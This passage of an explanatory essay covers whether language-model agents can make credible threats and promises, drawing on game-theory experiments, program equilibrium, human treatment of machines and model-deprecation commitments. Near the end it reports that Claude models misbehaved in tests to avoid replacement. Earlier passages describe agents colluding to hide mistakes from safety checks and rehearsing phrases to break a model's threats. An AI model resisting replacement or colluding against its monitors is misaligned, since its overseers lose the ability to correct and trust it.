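| It moved in the right direction but missed | 2 |
| It did not move | 3 |
| It moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| It appeared only in the altered game, at about the usual human level | 1 |
| The model had no clear cut-off in the altered game | 3 |

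Only one model chose correctly, and it was the only one trained to reason. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, although refusing would have brought it 40. People in ordinary ultimatum games often start accepting at about a third of the total, so the model seems to have applied a rule it had learned. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have brought it 40.

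Anger can't explain why two models refused an offer of 30 less often when refusing earned them 40 than when it earned them nothing. Someone insulted enough to refuse 30 and get nothing should be at least as willing to refuse it and get 40. However, these models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and larger ones may respond better to the payoffs.

A memorized habit of refusing unfair offers can still deter people in situations that resemble the experiment. But a dispute about a late delivery or an unpaid invoice is not much like an ultimatum game, so a supplier can learn little from a model's refusals in the laboratory about what it would do in such a dispute.

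### Retaliating for oneself

The onlooker in Liu and colleagues' game has lost nothing, whereas most threats concern wrongs against the person making them. A model could punish unfairness to others severely and still tolerate being cheated itself. Such a model would defend its owner's interests poorly in a negotiation.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, agents could put tokens into a shared pot, then spend one token to remove three from another agent. Agents that lost tokens to punishment in one round were hardly more likely to punish anyone in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. They couldn't see who had punished them, which makes retaliation harder, but in human groups punished free riders do seem to retaliate against cooperators.

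The agents also often punished the wrong targets. In three of the six sizes, they punished higher contributors more, and calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" did not explain this. The option to punish raises final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20 in human groups, but it lowered them slightly in Teo's groups. Bin Tareaf found that agents bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs, yet final contributions fell in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible. So models may readily pay to punish without giving anyone a reason to behave better.

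Newer models respond to what their partners do. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in repeated games, including several variants of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Cooperated after partner cooperated | Cooperated after partner cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
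| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

By retaliating, Claude and Gemini give a partner a strong reason not to cheat. GPT-5 Nano gives none, because it cheats whatever its partner does, and Llama slightly rewards cheating. But retaliation requires no sacrifice in Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma. A player whose partner cheats gets 1 point by cheating too and 0 by cooperating, so a purely selfish player would also retaliate. The results show that some models can make cooperation conditional, which is necessary for a threat, but they don't show that these models would carry out a threat at a loss to themselves.

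### How much an opponent has to fear

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that models tend to reject low offers unless told to act purely as maximizers. This exception weakens a model's threat to refuse. Suppose a model refuses an offer of 1 out of 10 nine times in ten under ordinary instructions, but never when its owner has told it to maximize its earnings. Suppose also that a proposer will offer 5 instead of 1 only if the chance that the model would refuse 1 is above four in nine. He should then offer 5 only if he thinks the chance that the model has been told to maximize is below about 50%.

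Sensitivity to wording therefore weakens a threat but doesn't always destroy it. In business, though, an opponent can reasonably expect the model to have been told to make money, since most owners want that from their agents. The opponent also writes part of what the model reads, so during a negotiation he could point out that refusing will only leave it worse off, or ask it what a player who wanted the most money would do. If this reliably makes the model accept, its threat is worthless against anyone who knows the trick. An angry person can be persuaded to accept too, but what works on one person may fail on the next, whereas a sentence that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others.

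### Testing a model's own threats

In the experiments on costly punishment, models could punish but did not first threaten to do so. To test their threats, researchers could have a model and another agent divide something other than money, such as ten hours of computing time. In half the runs, chosen at random, the model would first have to announce the lowest offer it would accept. A script would then make offers of every size, to show what the model does when a threat fails. If the model refuses offers of up to 2 hours without a threat, but up to 4 hours after threatening to refuse anything below 5, then making the threat has led it to refuse offers it would otherwise accept.

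Refusing a low offer would have to deprive the model of something it needs, such as computing time for its next task. The model should also be told that the game is played only once, because otherwise it might refuse a low offer in order to protect its reputation. In some runs, a random draw would set the offer, rather than the other agent. People refuse low offers less often in that case, so a model that refused just as often would be reacting to the size of the offer rather than to being wronged. The researchers would then repeat all the runs with an instruction to maximize earnings, and with a message from the other agent urging the model to be sensible.

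To find out whether the threats influence anyone, researchers would have to replace the script with opponents who choose their own offers. Other models may be unsuitable opponents. In preliminary experiments for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), some models seemed never to give in to threats, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. Researchers can't tell whether a particular threat was credible from an opponent that gives in to every threat or to none. They could screen opponents by telling them the exact chance of retaliation and keeping only those that offer more when it is higher.

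## Can an agent that can be edited and copied bind itself?

A human trustee can't switch off her conscience when it's time to repay an investor, but the owner of a software trustee can do something very similar. Once the investor has handed over his 10, the owner can retrain the model, instruct it to keep whatever it receives, or replace it with another model. Suppose the investor tested the model beforehand and it repaid him 95% of the time. He should invest only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds, so he can accept a chance of just under 30% that the owner will swap the model for one that never repays. If he thinks a swap is more likely than that, he should keep his money despite the test results.

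People change too, as when they talk themselves out of guilt or their anger cools, but they can't change whenever it suits them. A model's owner may need to add only one sentence to its instructions to change how it behaves.

### Forgetting, renaming and copying

A promise can also fail because the agent isn't running when it's time to keep it. Many language-model agents run only when someone sends them a message. If such an agent promises to check on a delivery tomorrow and nobody messages it that day, it won't check. *Empty Commitments* (2026) uses its title for promises that the agent has no means of carrying out. It treats "once you send the file, I'll review it" separately, because the agent will run again when the file arrives. Guilt helps people with this problem as well as with temptation, since an unkept promise tends to keep bothering them.

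An agent may be able to escape its reputation by changing its name. If exposure would cost a trustee 150 in later business, she would be foolish to cheat an investor out of 15. But suppose a software trustee can start again under a new name for 2, and investors treat newcomers as well as they treat established agents. It then gains 13 each time it cheats and changes its name. Investors who know this will distrust all newcomers, including honest ones. A person can also escape her reputation by moving to another city, but her conscience can still make her feel guilty about cheating.

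Copying damages threats the most. An opponent who can download the same model, or pay to use it, can rehearse a negotiation as often as he likes. Suppose one phrase in a thousand makes the model accept an offer it has threatened to refuse. If he tries phrases at random, he has a 63% chance of finding a working one within 1,000 attempts and 99% within 5,000. He then needs to use it only once in the real negotiation. With an angry person he gets perhaps two or three attempts, and the failed ones may make her angrier.

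### Programs that read each other before acting

Software can also show others exactly how it makes its decisions, which people can't do. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program to a shared computer, and the programs, like Danielson's, can read each other before they choose. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by switching programs while the others kept theirs.

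In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. Each player submits a program to play for her. Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own, then cooperates if the two are identical and defects if they aren't. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, so she gets at most 1. Neither has any reason to switch, even though they play only once and have no reputation to protect.

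The program is like a promise that the other player can check in advance. The check is exact and doesn't reduce anyone's payoff, whereas the cooperators in Frank's model had to give up some of their payoff to find out what a partner was like. But the commitment depends on the shared computer, which runs the programs as submitted, so nobody can change one after someone else has relied on it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that this approach has difficulty when others can't inspect all of the code, or when an owner can modify it after the inspection.

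Requiring identical text also makes cooperation fragile. In *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program makes both defect. They also defect if one programmer words the same rule differently, as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two people who wrote their programs independently would almost certainly fail to cooperate.

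An obvious repair is to run the other program and copy its choice, but two programs that did this would wait for each other forever, the same trouble that Danielson had with his conditional cooperators. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. Suppose ε is 10%. When two of these programs meet, the first will probably run the second, which will probably run the first, and so on. At every step there is a 10% chance that the program cooperates outright, which ends the chain after nine simulations on average. Every program further up the chain then copies the choice below it, so both players always cooperate.

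Against this program, a player who always defects gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. If ε is 10%, she gets 1.3 instead of the 3 she could get by cooperating. Defecting would be better only if ε were above two thirds, the limit given in Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. The same paper shows that the program also cooperates with some very different programs that search for a mathematical proof that the other player will cooperate. An extra space in the other program's code doesn't affect any of these programs, because they respond to what the other program does.

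Simulation becomes harder with three players. Each program has to run two others, each of which may run two more, and if ε is below one half the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, avoid this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which limit how deeply the simulations can nest.

Readable programs can enforce unfair bargains as well as fair ones. Tennenholtz proved that they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could secure if the others tried to punish her. In the prisoner's dilemma above, one player could submit a program that cooperates 60% of the time if the other player's program always cooperates with it, and never otherwise. If the other player accepts, the first gets 3.4 on average and the other gets 1.8, which is still more than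 the 1 he would get by refusing.

### One copy as evidence about the others

When one copy of a model cheats, investors learn a great deal about every other copy with the same instructions, whereas they learn little about other human trustees when one person cheats. Suppose an owner runs 1,000 copies, each of which expects to earn 15 from its next investor. One breach gains 15, but if it becomes public, it puts 15,000 at risk. An owner with many copies therefore has a strong reason to make sure each one keeps its word, provided that investors can recognize them as copies.

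Copies may also cooperate with each other without a promise. In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose a player thinks her partner will choose as she does with probability *s*. Cooperating then brings her 3*s* on average and defecting brings *s* + 4(1 − *s*), so she should cooperate if *s* is above two thirds. This reasoning is controversial because her choice doesn't cause her partner's. It is more plausible for two copies of a program than for two people.

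In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never at 100%.

A cheat could easily abuse these scores, gaining a partner's cooperation just by claiming to be similar. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise, and models that read another model's reasoning tended to judge it very similar to their own. Kundu and colleagues also point out that exact copies are rare in practice, since two agents would need the same underlying model, surrounding software and instructions.

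### What today's models can learn about each other

Language models fit the theory of readable programs poorly. Anyone who has a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, can read them, but nobody can work out from them whether the model will repay an investor. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do, although another program can still run it and observe the result. Someone with a copy of the model can test whether it keeps a promise this way, but can also search for a phrase that stops it from carrying out a threat.

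A model can instead hand its decision to a short program that others can understand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models can understand such programs. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

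Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other over ten matches, and let them rewrite the programs after each match. Some agents had instructions to maximize their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and others simply to maximize their score. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful types spread, either honest or deceptive agents could come to dominate in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told simply to maximize their score came to dominate.

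This is weaker evidence about visible code than it seems, because each match lasted ten rounds and a program could reward or punish its opponent's moves without reading any code. The agents soon relied on that approach, and their programs examined the opposing code much less after the first match.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used strategies written in ordinary language instead of code. Nine short documents each described how a player would decide whether to share a sum equally or take all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 applied each document to every player, after reading that player's document too. The winning strategy was to share with anyone who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking everything came last. Against these opponents, a player who always took everything had little chance, because only the player who always shared gave it anything.

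With Glass's payoffs, receiving a share was worth about five times what a player lost by giving one, so players gained a lot from writing documents that others would recognize as cooperative. Unlike an exact comparison of texts, a model can recognize a cooperative rule however it is worded, but it may also misread one. Glass's players couldn't publish one document and follow another, because Claude applied the text that everyone could read, whereas a real agent could show its partners an honest-looking set of instructions and run on different ones.

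Owners may not always want their agents to be readable. Some safety schemes have AI agents check each other's work, and these schemes fail if the agents cooperate to hide mistakes. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux and Formenti, 2026) reports experiments in which programs cooperated more when they could see more of each other. In a safety scheme like this, that would mean more collusion.

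### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

An agent that can't bind itself may still cooperate if something outside it changes what it gains by cheating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with six models and four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a trust game. Every model had instructions to maximize its own points. When they played once without any of these outside changes, all the models except the older GPT-4o nearly always defected.

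With a mediator, players could let a third party choose for them according to a public plan, for example to cooperate if both players hand over the decision and to defect on behalf of a player whose partner hasn't. With a contract, players could agree to payments that depended on their actions. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If a contract makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2, a lone defector ends up with 1 and the other player with 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

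The table shows average earnings under each arrangement, on a scale where 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Average across the six models | After the better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
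| New partners, with their recent actions visible | 32% | – |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' actions visible too | 23% | – |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Reputation worked worst, and giving the models more information about a partner's past made it work less well. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. A good reputation can't motivate an agent to keep its promises if its partners don't reward it. The reputation account of human emotions depends on people paying close attention to each other's records, and these models were poor at using their partners' records.

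Contracts worked best, and they require only that a model can tell which choice earns it more points. But the game's software transferred the points automatically. In most real dealings, somebody has to detect the breach, find the agent's owner and collect the money.

### Proof of identity, deposits and liability

An investor who fears that the owner will swap the model could ask for proof of which model is running. Software can compute a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if anyone alters a single number in the file, and some computer chips can sign a statement of what they have loaded. The proof would need to cover the model's instructions as well as its weights, because a new instruction can change what a model does just as retraining can. It would show only that this is the model the investor tested, so he would still have to rely on his tests to predict how it will behave.

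A registry could make renaming harder by giving each agent an identifier tied to its owner, so that a breach under one name would count against the next. When nobody can trace the owner, the agent could leave a deposit with a third party, which it would forfeit if it kept the investor's money. Cheating brings a trustee an extra 15, so a deposit of more than 15 is enough if the third party always detects a breach. If it detects only half of them, the deposit has to be above 30, which is more than the sum the trustee is handling. A deposit still binds an owner who edits the agent, because the owner would lose the money. Its weak point is the third party, whom the owner might pay to ignore a breach, as Schelling's house buyer found.

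The owner's legal liability can also back an agent's promises, without anyone setting money aside. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay; according to another page on the same website, it did not accept applications after travel.

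Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It had to pay Moffatt the C$650.88 difference between the full and reduced fares, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

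The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation rather than a breach of contract, so it did not decide that a chatbot can make a binding promise. Business Law Today also notes that this was not a court decision. Still, Moffatt got roughly what the chatbot had offered. The outcome did not depend on whether the chatbot remembered the conversation or whether the airline had since corrected the chatbot. Liability solves the problem of editing better than any test of the model can, because the owner can't escape the debt by changing the software.

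Liability works less well when claims are small. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and waited until February 2024 for a decision. If only one in ten customers pursued a similar claim, an airline would pay that customer about $812 and save about $5,860 on the other nine. Liability also doesn't help when nobody can identify the owner or the owner has no money.

### The race to commit first

Liability does little to make threats credible, since nobody sues an agent for failing to punish them. An owner could instead arrange for the agent to lose a deposit if it backs down, or hand the decision to a program that nobody can alter. This is dangerous because both sides may do it at once.

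Suppose two agents have to divide 10. If neither commits itself, they take 5 each. If only one commits itself to taking 9 or nothing, the other does best to accept 1. If both commit before either knows what the other has done, they get nothing. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. If they have to choose at the same moment, committing and not committing are equally good for an agent when the other commits 80% of the time. If both commit 80% of the time, they will both commit, and get nothing, 64% of the time. Each gets 1.8 on average, compared with 5 if neither commits.

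*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a danger for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent doesn't care whether someone's earlier malice made its options poor, so it will accept the 1. This gives others a reason to race to commit first. A responder known to get angry at unfair demands gives them no such reason, because she would refuse the 1 however early the other side committed. Software may be more prone to these races than people, because it can commit itself in a fraction of a second and its owner can install a new commitment whenever one looks useful.

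*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that each side should not simulate the other until it has made its own commitment. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now hopes only that the proposal would keep a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

A mandatory delay might help less powerful agents. Commitments could become binding only after an hour, during which each side could see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. Two agents that had both demanded 9 would then have time to back down. Each would still prefer the other to withdraw first, so the rules would also have to specify who must decide first.

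## Do people treat promises to and from machines as binding?

A deal between a person and a machine can also fail because of the person. A software agent acting as the investor should hand over its 10 only if the human trustee is likely to repay a machine.

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Algorithm exploitation*, a set of nine experiments with people in the United States. In the first experiment, 403 people played a trust game. The first player could end the game, which gave both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chose between 70 points for each of them and 100 for himself or herself with nothing for the first player. Each point was worth 2 cents. Some participants knew their partner was a person, and others knew it was an AI system, which the researchers had programmed to cooperate as often as people did.

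| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| First players who trusted | 74% | 78% |
| Second players who expected their partner to trust them | 79% | 83% |
| Second players who shared after their partner trusted them | 75% | 34% |

People trusted the machine as readily as they trusted each other, but two thirds of them took everything when it trusted them. Trusting gives a higher average score than ending the game only if the chance that the second player will share is above three in seven, or about 43%. At the rates in the table, a human who trusts a person gets 53 points on average, but a machine gets only 24, less than the 30 it would keep by ending the game.

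People seem to have cheated machines mainly for the money, rather than because they enjoyed beating them. Karpus and colleagues tested this with a game in which betraying a cooperative partner put a player ahead of the partner but cut the player's own payoff from 100 to 50. In this game, 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a person, and the difference was not significant.

In the last experiment, the partner took a risk for the participant's sake with no prospect of extra profit. The participant could then share $2 equally or keep it all. When the partner was a person, 43% shared, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Participants who kept everything felt less guilty when the partner was an AI.

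### Guilt towards machines

In an earlier study, *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) had participants play several bargaining and sharing games with people and with machines. Participants envied machines as much as they envied people, but felt considerably less guilt towards machines. This puts machines at a disadvantage, because people may resent a machine's gains and still not mind when it loses.

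The difference varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and a prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 56% of second players shared with an AI and 66% with a person. If 56% share, a machine that trusted people would earn 39 points on average, so trusting would be worthwhile. The gap between 56% and 66% wasn't statistically significant, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one it observed across the two games. Japanese participants may therefore also treat machines a little worse.

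Participants who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt from 0 to 6. The average was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, where people who had exploited a person averaged 1.5. The American figures may understate how differently people feel about cheating humans and machines, because those who would feel worst about cheating a person mostly don't do it and so aren't included in the average. Karpus and colleagues warn that they have shown only a correlation between guilt and cooperation. Japanese participants may also have been more likely to imagine a human who would benefit from the AI's points.

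Nobody benefited from those points, so cheating the AI arguably harmed no one. *Social preferences toward humans and machines*, which reviewed more than 160 studies and ran an experiment with 1,198 people, found that participants treated machines much better when they knew a person would receive the machine's earnings. But in a 2025 experiment with 3,552 people, Fabian Dvorak and colleagues let ChatGPT make decisions for some of the players, and those players' partners became less fair, less cooperative and less trustworthy, even though the players still received the money. This didn't happen when the partners were unsure whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding.

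A company could therefore get better treatment for its agents by hiding that they are machines. Karpus and colleagues point out that this could backfire, because people who suspect that any partner may be a machine could start exploiting humans too.

### Feeling committed to a robot

Participants in these experiments hadn't promised the machine anything. Whether a promise would have made them more honest depends on why people keep promises. If they do it to avoid disappointing others, a promise won't bind someone who thinks a machine expects nothing or can't be disappointed. But if people mainly dislike breaking their word, a promise to a machine could still bind them. Running Charness and Dufwenberg's hidden-action game with an AI as the investor would be a good way to find out.

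People may also feel bound to a machine without believing that they owe it anything. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, give the example of a man who picks up a ball while tidying the living room. His dog bounds over, expecting a game, and he feels he ought to throw the ball although he never meant to play. They call this feeling a sense of commitment and say it arises when someone believes that someone else is counting on them. A robot could therefore make people feel committed to it even if the objection is right that robots can't really commit themselves because they only follow their programming.

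In *The Perception of a Robot Partner's Effort Elicits a Sense of Commitment*, Székely, Powell and colleagues (2019) tested whether people feel more committed to a robot partner that seems to make an effort. Twenty-six people steered a snake around a screen to collect apples, supposedly together with a humanoid robot in Italy. The apples appeared more and more slowly, and participants could end each round whenever they liked. Before each round, the robot seemed to solve either an easy or a difficult captcha, a puzzle made of distorted letters, to unlock the game. Participants kept playing for 83.5 seconds on average after a difficult captcha and 74.0 seconds after an easy one. In an earlier experiment, where participants knew that their partner was an algorithm, its apparent effort made no difference.

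The robot's effort was fake, since a simple program controlled the snake and nobody solved any captchas. In *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, Michael (2022) concludes that people respond to the appearance of effort even if they don't believe the task matters to their partner. *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment* reports that people put more effort into teaching a robot if it had seemed to make an effort when teaching them. Coordinating with a robot had less effect. When Michael and others showed people videos of someone helping a robot to tidy up, viewers did not expect the helper to stay significantly longer when the two worked as a chain than when they worked separately.

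A sense of commitment that adds ten seconds to a dull game may not stop anyone from taking money. The snake experiment was also small, and the researchers excluded six people who completed too few rounds in the hour. But if the effect is real, it is easy to abuse. A shopping assistant could pretend to search hard for a bargain so that customers feel obliged to buy.

Making machines seem more human does not reliably change how people treat them. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) measured trust in several countries by how many of 100 points people sent to an AI trustee. More humanlike designs made people see the AI as more human, but the effects on trust varied by country. Lee, Lucas and Gratch found that giving an artificial agent signs of a mind has different effects in simple sharing games than in negotiations.

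### When a model acts for someone else

Most commercial agents will bargain on behalf of a person, and their threats will be harder to use if people think that machines should not punish anyone. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) studied this in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, with 2,658 participants in Britain and the United States. Participants rated how socially appropriate various decisions were, and the researchers coded the ratings from −1 to 1. Participants could earn a bonus for giving the most common answer, so the ratings show what people think others approve of.

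In the first experiment, someone either divided £10 with a recipient who had no say or had a language model do it for them. People judged an equal split the most appropriate choice in both cases, but they judged eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate when the model made them. Giving the recipient £4, for example, scored about 0.21 lower.

The second experiment used the ultimatum game. Participants judged it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. Ratings for rejecting the lowest offers were about 0.1 lower when the model did it, but these differences weren't significant after correcting for the eleven offers tested. People therefore seem to think that a model may refuse an unfair offer. An owner who lets a model threaten to reject unfair offers need not fear much extra disapproval, though these ratings don't show whether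 the model would carry out the threat.

Participants also judged how appropriate it was for a person to reject a model's offer. They found rejecting a low offer equally appropriate whether a model or a person had made it. They found rejecting an offer of more than half more appropriate when a model had made it, perhaps because the model was giving away too much of its owner's money.

People's behavior can differ from what they approve of. As Niszczota and Antoniou note, Dvorak and colleagues found that people demanded more before accepting an offer from a language model, and another 2025 experiment found that people rejected low offers more often when they came from an AI. But an experiment published in 2003 found that people reacted more strongly to low offers from humans than from computers. People may see a low offer from a simple computer as bad luck, but blame a language model's owner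 for using it to make one.

*Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four experiments in which people made fairer decisions in ultimatum games and negotiations when they had an agent act for them. Instructing an agent in advance may lead people to think about the whole situation instead of the offer in front of them. But in *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, the same researchers found that people who told their own agents to be fair acted selfishly towards agents that represented others. People are therefore likely to treat an agent with fair instructions worse than it treats them.

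### Machines that look angry

Software can easily display anger. In a 2011 study by Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch, people negotiated with agents they knew were computers. They conceded more to agents that expressed anger than to those that expressed happiness, whether the agents used words or facial expressions.

A later study by the same three researchers, *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*, found a limit to this. People negotiated with an on-screen character that they believed was controlled by either a person or a computer. An angry character won larger concessions than a neutral one only if people thought a person controlled it. The earlier experiment may have shown an effect because it compared anger with happiness, which can make a negotiator look easy to satisfy.

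An angry face becomes less useful to a machine as more machines fake one. In an ultimatum game over 10, a proposer does better by offering 5 than 1 only if the chance that the responder will refuse 1 is above four in nine, or about 44%. Suppose 30% of machines really would refuse. If only those machines look angry, an angry face reliably shows that the threat is real. If half of the others look angry too, 46% of angry-looking machines would refuse, which is just enough to make 5 the better offer. If all machines look angry, only 30% of them would refuse, so the proposer should offer 1, and looking angry no longer helps even the machines that would refuse.

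### Promises to retired models

Developers also make promises to models. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on them. One of its reasons was that Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in tests to avoid being replaced. A model that believes its weights will be kept may have less reason to misbehave.

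A company's promise to preserve a model's weights is credible mostly because it is cheap to keep. Guilt towards a stored file is probably a weak safeguard, and a model, unlike a customer, can't sue. Suppose storing a model costs $10,000 a year, and news of its deletion would do $10 million of damage to the company's reputation. Keeping the weights is then worthwhile if the chance of exposure is above one in a thousand. Employees, users and researchers might care about a breach, and later models could learn of it from their training text. Old weights are also useful for research, which gives the company a reason to keep them regardless of the promise.

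For the same reasons, the promise is weak evidence that a company would keep a more expensive one, such as continuing to run an old model for years. The promise also covers only the lifetime of the company. If Anthropic were closing down, it would have little reason to protect its reputation, and its creditors or a buyer might see no reason to pay for storage.

The model also cannot check whether a promise made to it is genuine. Developers often test models in invented situations, as in the blackmail experiments, so a model has good reason to doubt a promise that appears in its instructions. A published promise is more credible because outsiders can hold the developer to it, but the developer still controls what the model reads about it.

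An independent archive could solve part of this problem by holding an encrypted copy of each retired model. The company could publish a fingerprint of the weights on the day it retires a model, and the archive could confirm every year that its copy still matches. The copy could outlast the company if storage were funded in advance. Someone would still have to keep the decryption key safe, since a thief with both the key and the file would have a working model.
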